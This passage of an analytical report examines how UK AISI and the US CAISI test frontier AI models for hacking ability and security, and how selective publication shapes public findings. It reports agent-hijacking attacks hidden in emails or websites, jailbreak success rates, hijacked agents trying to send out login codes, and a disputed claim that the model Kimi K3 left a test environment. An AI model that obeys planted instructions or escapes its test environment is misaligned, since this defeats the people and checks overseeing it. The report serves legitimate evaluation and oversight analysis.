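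Epoch AI's conclusion supports half of Anthropic's claim, that Mythos Preview was a large advance in exploiting flaws, which is mostly what the index measures. Leading models had nearly maxed out every suitable benchmark Epoch AI knew of for finding flaws in source code, so it looked at real vulnerability reports instead. Serious flaws reported by 21 organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. In curl, which is heavily audited software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

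According to its notes, Epoch AI had to leave out the newer Mythos Preview's result on "Cooling Tower" because UK AISI hadn't given the average number of steps the model completed. For ExploitBench, Epoch AI could download full records of the runs for nearly every model. UK AISI's own staff can go back to the institute's records. McFadyen and colleagues reused five runs per model of "The Last Ones" to study how spending affects scores, counting each of the range's nine milestones as a submitted answer, which an outsider with only the chart couldn't have done.

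### Comparing models on the same tests

Companies often run the same type of test in different ways, which makes their system cards hard to compare. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI runs 34 of the 40 web applications in CVE-Bench, a benchmark of known software flaws, and gives its models neither the code nor a description of the flaw. On its own capture-the-flag tasks, OpenAI counts success over 12 attempts, while UK AISI reports the average success rate of a single attempt. A model that solved a task 20% of the time would score 20% by UK AISI's method, but it would pass about 93% of the time by OpenAI's if one success in 12 independent attempts was enough.

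CAISI's December 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking avoids this problem by testing seven models on the same eight benchmarks. The table shows the percentage of tasks that each of five models solved, as reported by NIST. It leaves out the other two, which were older DeepSeek models. Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek V3.1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss are open-weight.

| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3.1 |
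|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 50.5 | 36.7 |
| Cybench (hacking) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 56.2 | 54.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.3 | 89.0 |
| MMMLU (knowledge, many languages) | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 83.2 | 82.2 |
| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 83.8 | 79.3 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 93.1 | 86.2 |
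| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 84.3 | 77.6 |

With the full table, a researcher can check CAISI's summary. CAISI wrote that Kimi K2 Thinking was "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1 across all fields, "in particular cyber and mathematical reasoning". The largest gains were in those two fields, at almost 14 points on CVE-Bench and almost 7 on each mathematics test. The two models tied on Cybench, and scores on the knowledge tests moved by a point or less. The average gain over all eight tests was 4.3 points, so "modest" is reasonable, but someone who read only CAISI's sentence might think that hacking and mathematics had improved least.

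CAISI also said that Kimi K2 Thinking improved on the previous best open-weight models. It did so on seven of the eight tests, but on Cybench it scored 40%, below gpt-oss at 49.5%.

Small gaps in the table mean little. Cybench has 40 tasks, so the 7-point difference between Kimi K2 Thinking and Opus 4 is fewer than three tasks, and CAISI gives no error margins here. The 33-point gap between Kimi K2 Thinking and GPT-5 is about 13 tasks, which is much harder to attribute to chance. MMLU-Pro hardly separates the models, since four of the five in the table score within 1.2 points of each other.

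A shared method also has to stay the same between reports for readers to compare their results. CAISI measured Chinese government censorship in both this evaluation and its September 2025 report on DeepSeek, but it added questions in between. NIST warns readers not to compare the two sets of scores directly.

The table makes all these checks possible, but outsiders don't necessarily use it. Epoch AI's index includes both CVE-Bench and Cybench, and CAISI had published scores on both for seven models, but Epoch AI took its CVE-Bench scores from OpenAI's system cards and its Cybench scores from the benchmark's public leaderboard. It may have done so because mixing scores from testers with different methods would have made the index less consistent. A government table that covers a few models is also less useful for an index than a leaderboard that covers many.

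### Measuring how fast hacking ability grows

UK AISI has tested advanced models since November 2023, so it has a longer run of comparable results than most outsiders do. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* was its first public analysis of these results. The institute has revised its best-known trend figure, the time AI hacking ability takes to double, at least once.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, explains how the institute estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task at which the model would succeed 80% of the time. A task's length is how long a human expert would need to do it. The institute timed experts on more than a third of its short hacking tasks and asked experts to estimate the time for the rest. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

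The institute takes the best models at each point in time and fits an exponential curve to their horizons:

horizon after t months = starting horizon × 2^(t / doubling time)

In November 2025, it estimated a doubling time of 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months. A 16-minute horizon that doubles every 8 months reaches about 45 minutes after one year and a little over 2 hours after two. If it doubles every 4.7 months, it reaches about 94 minutes after one year and more than 9 hours after two.

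Part of the revision may reflect a change in the period measured rather than faster progress. The February estimate covers the period since late 2024, when models trained to reason at length first appeared, but AISI doesn't say what period the November estimate covered. The choice of period can have a large effect. In a separate study, the research firm Lyptus tested models with the help of ten security professionals and found a doubling time of 9.8 months counting from 2019 and 5.7 months counting from 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

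| Whose data | Type of task | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, November 2025 | hacking | not stated | 8 months |
| UK AISI, February 2026 | hacking | since late 2024 | 4.7 months |
| Lyptus Research | hacking | since 2019 | 9.8 months |
| Lyptus Research | hacking | since 2024 | 5.7 months |
| METR, analysed by UK AISI | software | since late 2024 | 4.2 months |

The three estimates for the recent period are close, although the testers used different tasks. The estimates aren't fully independent, because Lyptus based its method on METR's, and UK AISI's is very similar. All three could therefore share a flaw, such as relying on human completion times that are a poor guide to how hard a task is for an AI. Still, the agreement makes it unlikely that the trend is a quirk of UK AISI's own tasks.

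UK AISI also tested whether its result depended on any single model. When it left out one model at a time, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. That calculation doesn't include Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5, both of which did much better than the trend predicted. AISI says it isn't yet clear whether they are a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

The tasks may be too easy to measure how long the strongest models' time horizons are. The longest task would take an expert 12 hours, and only six would take 8 hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. Once a model solves nearly every task, the data can show that its horizon is long but not how long. The token limit reduces this problem by lowering scores, and it keeps old and new models comparable.

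Anyone who quotes the doubling time should include the date, the token limit and the 80% threshold. They should not treat it as a forecast, since AISI says its curve is neither a prediction nor a fixed law.

### Measuring how far open-weight models trail

In July 2026, UK AISI published its first estimate of how far the best open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones at hacking. When a closed model gains a dangerous skill, its developer can monitor users and block some requests. The lag is roughly how long network defenders have before a similar skill is available in a model without those controls.

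For each open-weight model, the institute finds a closed model that performs about as well and counts the months between their releases. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on short hacking tasks as two closed models from February, a lag of four months. On "The Last Ones" it got as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025, a lag of nearly seven months. The headline figure of 4 to 7 months comes from these two results. In internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the institute had found a lag of 6 to 10 months.

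To compare the two periods fairly, AISI used 70 of its 96 short tasks and gave each model five attempts at each. It then repeated the comparison with all 96 tasks and a limit of 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million, and each open-weight model still matched the same closed models. This suggests that the result doesn't depend on the lower token limit. However, the set has only eight expert-level tasks.

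Matching models by release date has a weakness when progress comes in jumps. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, were far better than the February models. An open-weight model somewhat better than the February models but well short of the April ones would still be matched with the February models. The measured lag can therefore stay the same while ability changes, then move by months at once. AISI says its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the April jump.

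The headline range also fits DeepSeek V4 Pro less well than GLM-5.2. On short tasks, V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On "The Last Ones" it fell below Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't among the best hacking models even when it came out. Its lag on the cyber range was therefore probably more than seven months. Together with the other published figures, that gives five answers for one model:

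| Estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI's reading of DeepSeek's scores | benchmarks that DeepSeek chose | about 2 months |
| DeepSeek's own statement | reasoning benchmarks | 3 to 6 months |
| UK AISI | short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| UK AISI | "The Last Ones" | probably over 7 months |
| CAISI | nine benchmarks in five fields | about 8 months |

These estimates measure different things, so they don't contradict one another. A researcher who wants to know how soon a skill will spread should use the estimate closest to that skill. For a long attack on a network, that is the estimate from the cyber ranges, although AISI considers it weaker evidence than the short tasks because there are so few ranges.

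The study also compares the cost per task. On short tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In the same comparison, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28, about 45 times less. These figures are calculated from advertised prices, and AISI notes that real costs may differ.

Outsiders soon began to interpret the results. In *Import AI 465*, a newsletter on AI research, Clark took the larger gap on the cyber range as a sign that open-weight models can look strong on tests but generalise less well than closed ones. AISI said that a model might stall on the range because it lacked a particular hacking skill or because it couldn't keep up a long plan, and that its data couldn't separate the two. Clark's reading is possible, but it goes further than AISI's, and he has an interest in the comparison because he co-founded Anthropic, which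 sells closed models. His newsletter is still a documented use of the study, because he quotes it, repeats its figures and builds an argument on them.

### Reusing the test software

Inspect, UK AISI's free evaluation toolkit, is the part of its work that other researchers can reuse most directly. The institute developed it with a company called Meridian Labs and released it in 2024. *BenchMarker* (2026), a study of flaws in multiple-choice tests, explains that an evaluation in Inspect has three parts:

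1. The task holds the data, such as questions and correct answers.
2. The solver is the system that attempts the task, usually a language model.
3. The scorer decides whether the attempt succeeded.

A researcher can change one part and keep the other two. *BenchMarker* does this with scorers that check the test questions instead of a model's answers. They look for questions that are badly written, that a model may have seen in training, or that it can answer through a shortcut. The paper reports that AstaBench, another benchmarking project, has also adopted Inspect.

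*Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) uses the Inspect toolkit to test agents. Its agent can read and write files and run Python code, and has at most ten turns to finish. According to the paper, Inspect makes such tests easier to repeat but is "not yet a universal standard". Governments also reuse Inspect, as CAISI did for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

These examples show adoption but not how common it is. At least six papers published between February and August 2026 cite Inspect, including the two above, and a full count would probably be much higher. The other four are *A²E* (2026), on auditing AI agents; *Mimir* (2026), on a small language model; *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), on whether AI helps beginners with biology; and *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026). The range of subjects is more informative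 than the number, since most of these papers have nothing to do with national security.

Shared software doesn't guarantee comparable results, because each user chooses the model's tools, its budget and the limits of its test environment. In August 2026, the American firm Frontier Security reported that Kimi K3 had left a test environment the firm had set up with UK AISI's free software. According to Insurance Journal (2026), a representative of the institute told Bloomberg that it wasn't involved in the test, that the software had no "inherent vulnerability" and that the firm's configuration had caused the problem. The representative also said that the firm had offered no evidence for its claims. An earlier version of the story, The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026), appeared before the institute had replied and didn't mention that Frontier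 Security had worked independently, so a reader could easily have thought the government ran the test.

The tasks are often harder to reuse than the software. CAISI hasn't released PortBench, and the benchmark's value as a check on DeepSeek depended on keeping it secret. CAISI says it plans to publish a detailed description, which would let others build a similar benchmark but not repeat CAISI's test of V4 Pro exactly.

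### Citing the findings

Researchers also cite what the institutes have learned about testing. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* cites Inspect, UK AISI's cyber range study and a 2025 CAISI page about models that cheat on evaluations. The CAISI page is a good example of a publication that helps outsiders without ranking models, because anyone who tests agents needs to know how they cheat, whichever company built them.

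Any effect on policy is harder to trace. UK AISI says it tracks hacking ability to help governments prepare, and works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which advises businesses. The centre has published advice on using AI to find vulnerabilities and has written a blog post with the institute. This shows that the two bodies work together, but not which test results, if any, changed the advice. The centre could also have seen those results even if they had not been published, since both bodies are part of the British government.

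## How selection and framing limit what public reports show

A government tester decides which models to test, what to measure and which results to release. Each of these decisions can mislead readers even when every published number is correct. Readers therefore need to know how the tester made these decisions, as well as how it ran the tests.

### How selection changes an average

Take an invented example. An agency tests five foreign models and finds that they trail the best American model by 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 months. The true average is 6 months, but the average that readers calculate depends on what the agency publishes:

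| What the agency publishes | Gaps that readers see (months) | Average they calculate |
|---|---|---|
| every result | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 6 |
| only gaps of 6 months or more | 6, 8, 10 | 8 |
| only gaps of 6 months or less | 2, 4, 6 | 4 |

Every report is accurate in all three cases. Publishing more reports selected the same way wouldn't remove the bias. If the agency tested 500 models with the same spread of gaps and published only the results showing gaps of 6 months or more, readers would see 300 reports and still calculate a gap of 8 months, with a very small error margin. That margin covers chance variation in the published tests, not the effect of withholding the others.

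An agency's choice of which models to test can also skew its public reports, even if it chooses before seeing any results. CAISI has mostly reported on the strongest Chinese models available. It called Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release, and GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model from any country. Testing these models is the right way to judge how close China's best developers are to the frontier. But most Chinese models are weaker, so the average of CAISI's published gaps would understate how far a typical one trails.

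The choice of measures matters as much as the choice of models. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 includes two pairs of tests that give different impressions of the model's safety. One pair concerns agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, file or website that an AI agent will read. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks, and none of them hijacked GLM-5.2. It then used software to search for attacks tailored to each model, and GLM-5.2 resisted these less well than the closed American models, though better than other open-weight ones. The other pair concerns refusals. GLM-5.2 refused most of a set of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused during ten exploit-writing tasks. A report with only one test from each pair could have made the model look very safe or rather unsafe, depending on which tests it included.

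### The September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek

CAISI published its first evaluation of Chinese models on 30 September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. The 19 benchmarks included public ones and private ones that CAISI built with universities and other federal agencies. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that CAISI ran downloaded copies of the DeepSeek models instead of using DeepSeek's service.

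The best American model beat DeepSeek's V3.1 on almost every benchmark, with the largest gaps in hacking and software engineering. CAISI also found that one American model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance across 13 benchmarks. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies that model as GPT-5-mini. Downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025.

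The table shows some of the security and censorship results. The first row comes from CAISI's release and the others from Ticong's article. A jailbreak is a request worded to get around a model's refusals.

| Measure | DeepSeek model | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Answered openly malicious requests after a common jailbreak | 94% (R1-0528) | 8% |
| Tried to send out two-factor login codes after a hijacking attack | 37% (R1) | 4% |
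| Repeated misleading Communist Party talking points in English | 5% (V3.1) | 2–3% |
| Repeated misleading Communist Party talking points in Chinese | 12% (V3.1) | 2–3% |

CAISI's release presented some of these findings as ratios, stating that the DeepSeek models echoed four times as many misleading party narratives as the American ones. For V3.1, the ratio was between four and six in Chinese but only about two in English, where the difference was 2 or 3 percentage points. A company that wants a model to summarise English contracts might reasonably ignore that difference. The jailbreak result, by contrast, is large both as a ratio and in percentages.

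Ticong describes the last two rows as shares of responses. The figures are probably the average percentage of party talking points that a model agrees with, because CAISI's later report on Kimi K2 Thinking defines its score that way and refers readers to the DeepSeek report for the method. The questions covered Chinese history and politics, and there were 190 of them, according to iHLS.

The release opened with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's statement that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". CAISI's scores support "far behind" only in some subjects. DeepSeek's V3.1 trailed GPT-5 by a wide margin on the hacking benchmark Cybench, but was only about one point below the best American model on the general-knowledge test MMLU-Pro. Lutnick also said the results showed why relying on "foreign AI" is dangerous, although CAISI had tested models from just one foreign company.

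### The critics' case and the case for the findings

The fullest criticism is Hartford's *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, which calls the evaluation a "hit piece" meant to protect American companies. Hartford discloses that he builds AI models with their refusals removed. His interest in open models is a reason to check his objections but not to dismiss them.

He writes that CAISI found no backdoors or spyware in DeepSeek's models. That is true, but CAISI doesn't claim in its release that it found any. The release describes a simulation in which hijacked agents sent out login details, which is a failure to resist an attacker, not spying by DeepSeek.

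Hartford also accuses NIST of confusing two ways to use DeepSeek. The company's app sends data to servers in China, while a downloaded model can run on a private computer and send nothing. CAISI's security results don't depend on this difference, because a malicious email can fool an agent on a private server too. The criticism applies better to Lutnick's warning, since he didn't say which use he considered dangerous.

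The difference between a download and a service matters for the jailbreak results. In its 2026 report on GLM-5.2, CAISI explains that it compared downloaded Chinese models with American services that had their usual filters on, and that the Chinese companies' own services might give different results. If CAISI used a similar setup in 2025, the 94% figure applies to a downloaded copy of R1-0528 and not necessarily to DeepSeek's app.

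Hartford also complains that CAISI didn't test other open models, such as Meta's Llama or France's Mistral, which might have had similar weaknesses. He overlooks gpt-oss, an American open-weight model that CAISI did test. But one such model isn't enough to separate the effect of being Chinese from the effect of being open-weight, and CAISI's release gives only averages for the American models in the security tests. His request for a comparison with GPT-3, from 2020, is less useful, because nobody choosing a model in 2025 would have considered it.

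His point about political bias is stronger. CAISI counted how often models repeated the Chinese government's narratives and didn't run an equivalent test for the American government's. The result therefore shows that DeepSeek's models repeat Chinese narratives more often, but not that they are more biased overall.

Hartford also calls the private benchmarks unscientific because nobody outside CAISI can reproduce the results. But CAISI has good reason to keep some tasks secret, and anyone can try their own jailbreaks on a downloaded DeepSeek model. Outsiders can therefore check the general finding, though not the exact percentage.

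He says that CAISI gave no method for a price per token, but the 35% figure compares the total cost of reaching a similar level of performance, which Ticong says includes retries and tool use. However, the release's heading refers to "comparable U.S. models", while the figure is based on only one.

Supporters of the report thought it confirmed what they already believed. One person quoted by Axios said it bore out long-standing warnings that Chinese models are easier to subvert. Work by Huawei and Zhejiang University is better evidence for the findings. They produced a version of R1 that, according to Huawei, is more resistant to jailbreaks, so engineers in China also seem to have thought the original needed improvement.

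CAISI's later reports are also some evidence against deliberate distortion of the tests. In May 2026 it found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American model on most of the benchmarks it compared. In July it judged GLM-5.2 to be about as capable as GPT-5.2, which was six months older, a smaller lag than V4 Pro's eight months. An agency that only wanted to discredit Chinese models would have had good reason to omit these results.

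The weaknesses that CAISI measured in 2025 were probably real, but the Commerce Secretary's claim that foreign AI is dangerous went well beyond what the tests showed.

### How officials used the Kimi K3 result

Officials also drew broad conclusions from the joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July 2026. InternetUA's *Паніка через Kimi має припинитися* (2026) reports that Lutnick cited the assessment and that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, supported him. Sacks wrote that the panic over Kimi should stop because American models were still ahead, and he credited the president's light regulation. The assessment covered only hacking, so it can't show that American models lead in general, and it didn't examine the effects of regulation.

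Even for hacking, the size of the American lead depends on which models one compares. The joint assessment set Kimi K3's ExploitBench score against an average for unnamed leading models. Six days earlier, CAISI had published scores on the same benchmark for three American models by name:

| Model | ExploitBench score | Difference from Kimi K3's 32.2% |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed leading models (average) | 76.2% | 44 points |
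| Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 25 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 8.5 points |
| Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 6 points |

The last three rows are only a rough comparison, because the setup may have changed between the two reports. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in the first and 24.4% in the second. If Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 would also have gained three points, Kimi K3 was about 9 to 12 points behind them. The 44-point gap shows how far ahead the best American models are, but the gap between Kimi K3 and widely used American models appears to be much smaller.

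Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, used the same assessment to argue for more concern. In his letter to Lutnick, he stressed that Kimi K3's safeguards don't stop it from attempting cyberattacks, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation’s (CAISI) Lack* (2026).

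Members of the administration also didn't all need the same result. Thorbecke reports in *Kimi panic is a Sputnik moment for 'Open' AI* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said sanctions were "on the table" while accusing Chinese AI companies of theft. A weak score for Kimi K3 suited Sacks, but a strong one would have helped anyone arguing for sanctions. The result's usefulness to officials is therefore poor evidence that they influenced it.

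### Five reports on Chinese models, two on American ones

Both public reports on American models date from 2024, before the institute became CAISI. Since then, it has published five reports on Chinese models and none on American ones.

American models appear in the five later reports only for comparison, so readers learn how they score on tests chosen to assess a Chinese model, but not about flaws specific to American products. For example, CAISI found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which can browse websites on a user's behalf. CAISI first thought attackers couldn't exploit them, but then found that an attacker who combined them with agent hijacking could take remote control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites they were logged into. The public can read about this because OpenAI published its own account. Someone who relied only on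 CAISI's model reports might conclude that serious security problems occur mostly in Chinese models.

One reason for the imbalance is that the Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan directed CAISI to study Chinese frontier models and, "as appropriate", publish evaluations of their censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points. CAISI's release on DeepSeek mentions the directive but leaves out "as appropriate", which makes publication sound compulsory. Under the full wording, officials can withhold results and still follow the plan. The directive explains why CAISI reports on Chinese models, but it gives no reason to stop reporting on American ones.

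Access is another likely reason, since CAISI can test an open-weight model without any company's permission. But access can't be the whole explanation, because gpt-oss is also free to download and CAISI has used it only for comparison. The two reports from 2024 also show that a testing agreement doesn't rule out publication.

There is also political demand for reports on Chinese models. In a June 2026 letter to the White House, Senator Ted Budd supported CAISI and praised its research for helping businesses "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms" (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He argued that open findings help the whole field and asked the administration to allow publication "to the extent possible", but he didn't ask specifically for reports on American models.

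### The missing censorship results

CAISI measured censorship in its first two reports on Chinese models and in none of the next three. Other measures have also come and gone:

| Report | Censorship | Agent hijacking | Jailbreaks or refusals | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 and V3.1, September 2025 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | yes | no | no | yes |
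| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | no | no | no | no |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | no | no | hacking only | no |

In an August 2026 letter, Khanna cited reporting that CAISI had stopped publishing information about content manipulation while it lacked a permanent director, and he called this a "refusal to publish findings". The published reports do lack these results, but CAISI may not have run the tests, so the absence doesn't show that it had findings to withhold.

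The 2026 halt can't fully explain the change, because the V4 Pro report left out censorship on 1 May, more than a month before news of the halt. That report covered only ability and cost, so censorship wasn't the only topic it omitted. The Kimi K3 assessment was a quick test of hacking skill. The omission is harder to explain in the GLM-5.2 report, which runs to 21 pages and has separate chapters on agent security and safeguards but no censorship results.

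CAISI may have decided that hacking was more urgent after Mythos Preview appeared in April. It may also have been revising its censorship test, which it had already expanded once between the first two reports. Or it may have run the test and found little to report. Kimi K2 Thinking, for instance, was heavily censored in Chinese but not in English, Spanish or Arabic. Officials could also have told CAISI to avoid the subject, perhaps for diplomatic reasons. The published documents don't show which of these explanations is right. It would help most to know whether CAISI ran its censorship test on V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, because that would show whether it changed its testing or chose not to publish the results.

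CAISI's official job still covers propaganda and censorship. In late November 2026, its NIST web page listed "malign foreign influence" among the risks it assesses in foreign systems. Khanna asked whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for propaganda and censorship, and requested an answer by 1 September. CAISI has not published censorship scores for V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, so readers should treat the level of censorship in both models as unknown until it does.

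### How developers can influence a report

Testing under CAISI's agreements is voluntary, so developers can choose whether and when to submit a model. A company can wait to share an unreleased model until it has fixed the worst problems, and the companies that agree to testing may be more confident in their models than those that don't. The tested models may therefore be safer than average.

A company may also want to review a draft before publication for good reasons, such as pointing out a badly configured test, protecting trade secrets, or repairing a flaw before attackers read about it. But the review also gives it a chance to argue for softer wording or a delay. A report should state whether the company saw a draft, what changed as a result, and whether the company could block publication or only correct facts.

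CAISI can treat a developer fairly without giving it a say in the text of the report. For GLM-5.2, it used Z.ai's recommended settings and reproduced some of the company's published scores to check its own setup. It also used a special prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests, because scores were 5–10% lower without it. The report includes Z.ai's claims about the model's ability next to CAISI's findings, so readers can see where they disagree.

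CAISI's dependence on continued access is the hardest influence to detect. It risks losing early access if it embarrasses an American company, but not if it criticises an open-weight Chinese model. The count of five reports to none is what one would expect if CAISI were protecting its access, but the AI Action Plan's directive would produce the same count. No public document shows that CAISI softened or dropped a finding to please a company, but this is only mildly reassuring because a dropped finding would leave little public trace.

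### Making the selection visible

Medical researchers often register a trial before it starts, so that they can't quietly change what they measure after seeing the results. A government tester could do the same by publishing a dated plan that names the models, benchmarks, computing budgets and comparison models. The plan could name a secret benchmark without revealing its questions. CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks in advance when it tested V4 Pro, but NIST's page includes no dated plan that would let readers check this. A plan for Kimi K3 would have shown which tests the institutes dropped and how they chose the American models.

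Registration wouldn't make a one-sided plan balanced. CAISI could honestly register a test for Chinese propaganda and never plan one for American propaganda. Registration also wouldn't require the agency to publish anything.

Fixed publication rules would deal with selective reporting and framing. A rule might require a report with the same core measures on every released model above a certain level of ability or number of downloads, whatever its country of origin. CAISI would then have to report on models such as gpt-oss in their own right and explain any missing censorship score. Companies might share fewer unreleased models if publication were automatic, so a rule limited to released models would be easier to introduce. The rule would also need exceptions for dangerous details, and the agency should have to state when it uses one.

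A list of unpublished evaluations would show how much is missing. In the invented example, readers who see gaps of 6, 8 and 10 months calculate an average of 8. Suppose the agency also disclosed that it had tested two other models and withheld their results because the gaps were under 6 months. If neither model is ahead of the American leader, each missing gap is at least 0 and less than 6 months. The five gaps then add up to at least 24 months and less than 36, so the true average is at least 4.8 months and less than 7.2, which is lower than the 8 that readers calculated.

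NIST's statement that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations is a small step towards such a list. It gives a total but not the models, subjects or dates, so nobody can calculate similar limits from it. If naming an unreleased model would reveal a company's plans, the agency could list it after launch.

An agency can make exaggeration easier to spot by printing percentages next to ratios, naming the comparison models and keeping political statements off the findings page, though these measures would not stop an official from exaggerating a result. CAISI already does some of this. For example, its pages on V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 include no statement from the Commerce Secretary.

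## Why governments withhold results and how far the reasons reach

From the start, UK AISI planned to publish only part of what it found. In *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), it said it aimed to release "a select portion" of its results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive and national-security information. In *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year*, it explained that it couldn't release everything because the results "often contain sensitive material".

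A result may be called sensitive because publishing it might help attackers, spoil a test, or reveal classified information or what a developer shared in confidence. All four concerns are serious, but they apply to some parts of a report much more than to others.

### Results may help attackers

To measure a model's full capabilities, testers have to find out how to bring them out. Their records can therefore include a working cyberattack or the exact prompts that got past a company's filters. Anyone could copy these from a public report, including people who couldn't have produced them themselves, and the agency couldn't take them back.

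Government testers can also find weaknesses that ordinary attackers would probably miss. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), UK AISI had details of the company's safeguards that outsiders don't have, and OpenAI turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts. The company says this helped the institute find failures that would have been much harder for a malicious user to find. Publishing those failures in full would show attackers weaknesses they would have struggled to find without the same access.

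The argument for withholding is strong for instructions on breaking safeguards but much weaker for results. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports that the time UK AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way round a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, and that every system tested was still vulnerable to some kind of bypass. Readers learn from this that safeguards are improving but still fail, without learning how to break them. A researcher would also want to know how many people worked on each attempt and what access they had, since an attacker without that access might need much longer.

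### Published tasks lose their value

A published task stops being a fair test once developers have trained models on it, even by accident. Good tasks take experts a long time to write, and an agency can't make a published one secret again.

Publishing a test of safeguards could let a model look safer than it is. CAISI's private test of hacking refusals has only 30 requests, and a developer who knew them could train a model to refuse those 30 and little else. UK AISI gave a similar reason in 2024, saying it kept details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation.

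The best-documented case of a test leaking into training data is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs from 12 public Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026) describes how the company used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every task. For some tasks, each of the three could reproduce the original human repair or exact details of the problem, so each had seen at least part of the benchmark in training.

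GPT-5 had access to the answers and could have revealed them by accident. OpenAI used another model to check the strongest examples for this, then reviewed some of them by hand. It also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that looked almost impossible without inside knowledge. None of this measures how many points the models gained from having seen the tasks.

Secret tasks avoid the problem. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI checked this with both kinds of test:

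| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (public) | 75.3% | 87.1% | 11.8 points |
| PortBench (private) | 41.7% | 60.7% | 19.0 points |

GLM-5.2 trailed on both benchmarks, and by seven points more on the private one, whose tasks couldn't have been in its training data. The benchmarks involve different work, so the seven-point difference doesn't measure contamination. But a private test is still a useful check on a developer's claim because training on public tasks can't compromise it.

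### What secrecy costs a benchmark

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified also shows the main drawback of secret tasks. The company took 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved reliably in 64 attempts and had at least six experienced engineers review each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or 82 tasks:

- In 49 tasks, the tests rejected correct repairs that didn't match a detail the instructions never mentioned, such as the name of a function.
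- In 26 tasks, the tests checked for features that the instructions hadn't asked for.
- The other seven had various other problems.

OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model found difficult, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. Even so, 82 tasks are about 16% of the 500, and the best score at the time was 80.9%, so faulty tests could explain many of the remaining failures.

When OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024, three experts had already checked each of 1,699 candidate tasks to remove this kind of fault. The company then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and had to withdraw that advice too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the newer benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated review with human supervision flagged 200 tasks, and a separate group of engineers flagged 249. Some tests were so weak that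 incomplete repairs passed, which makes models look better than they are.

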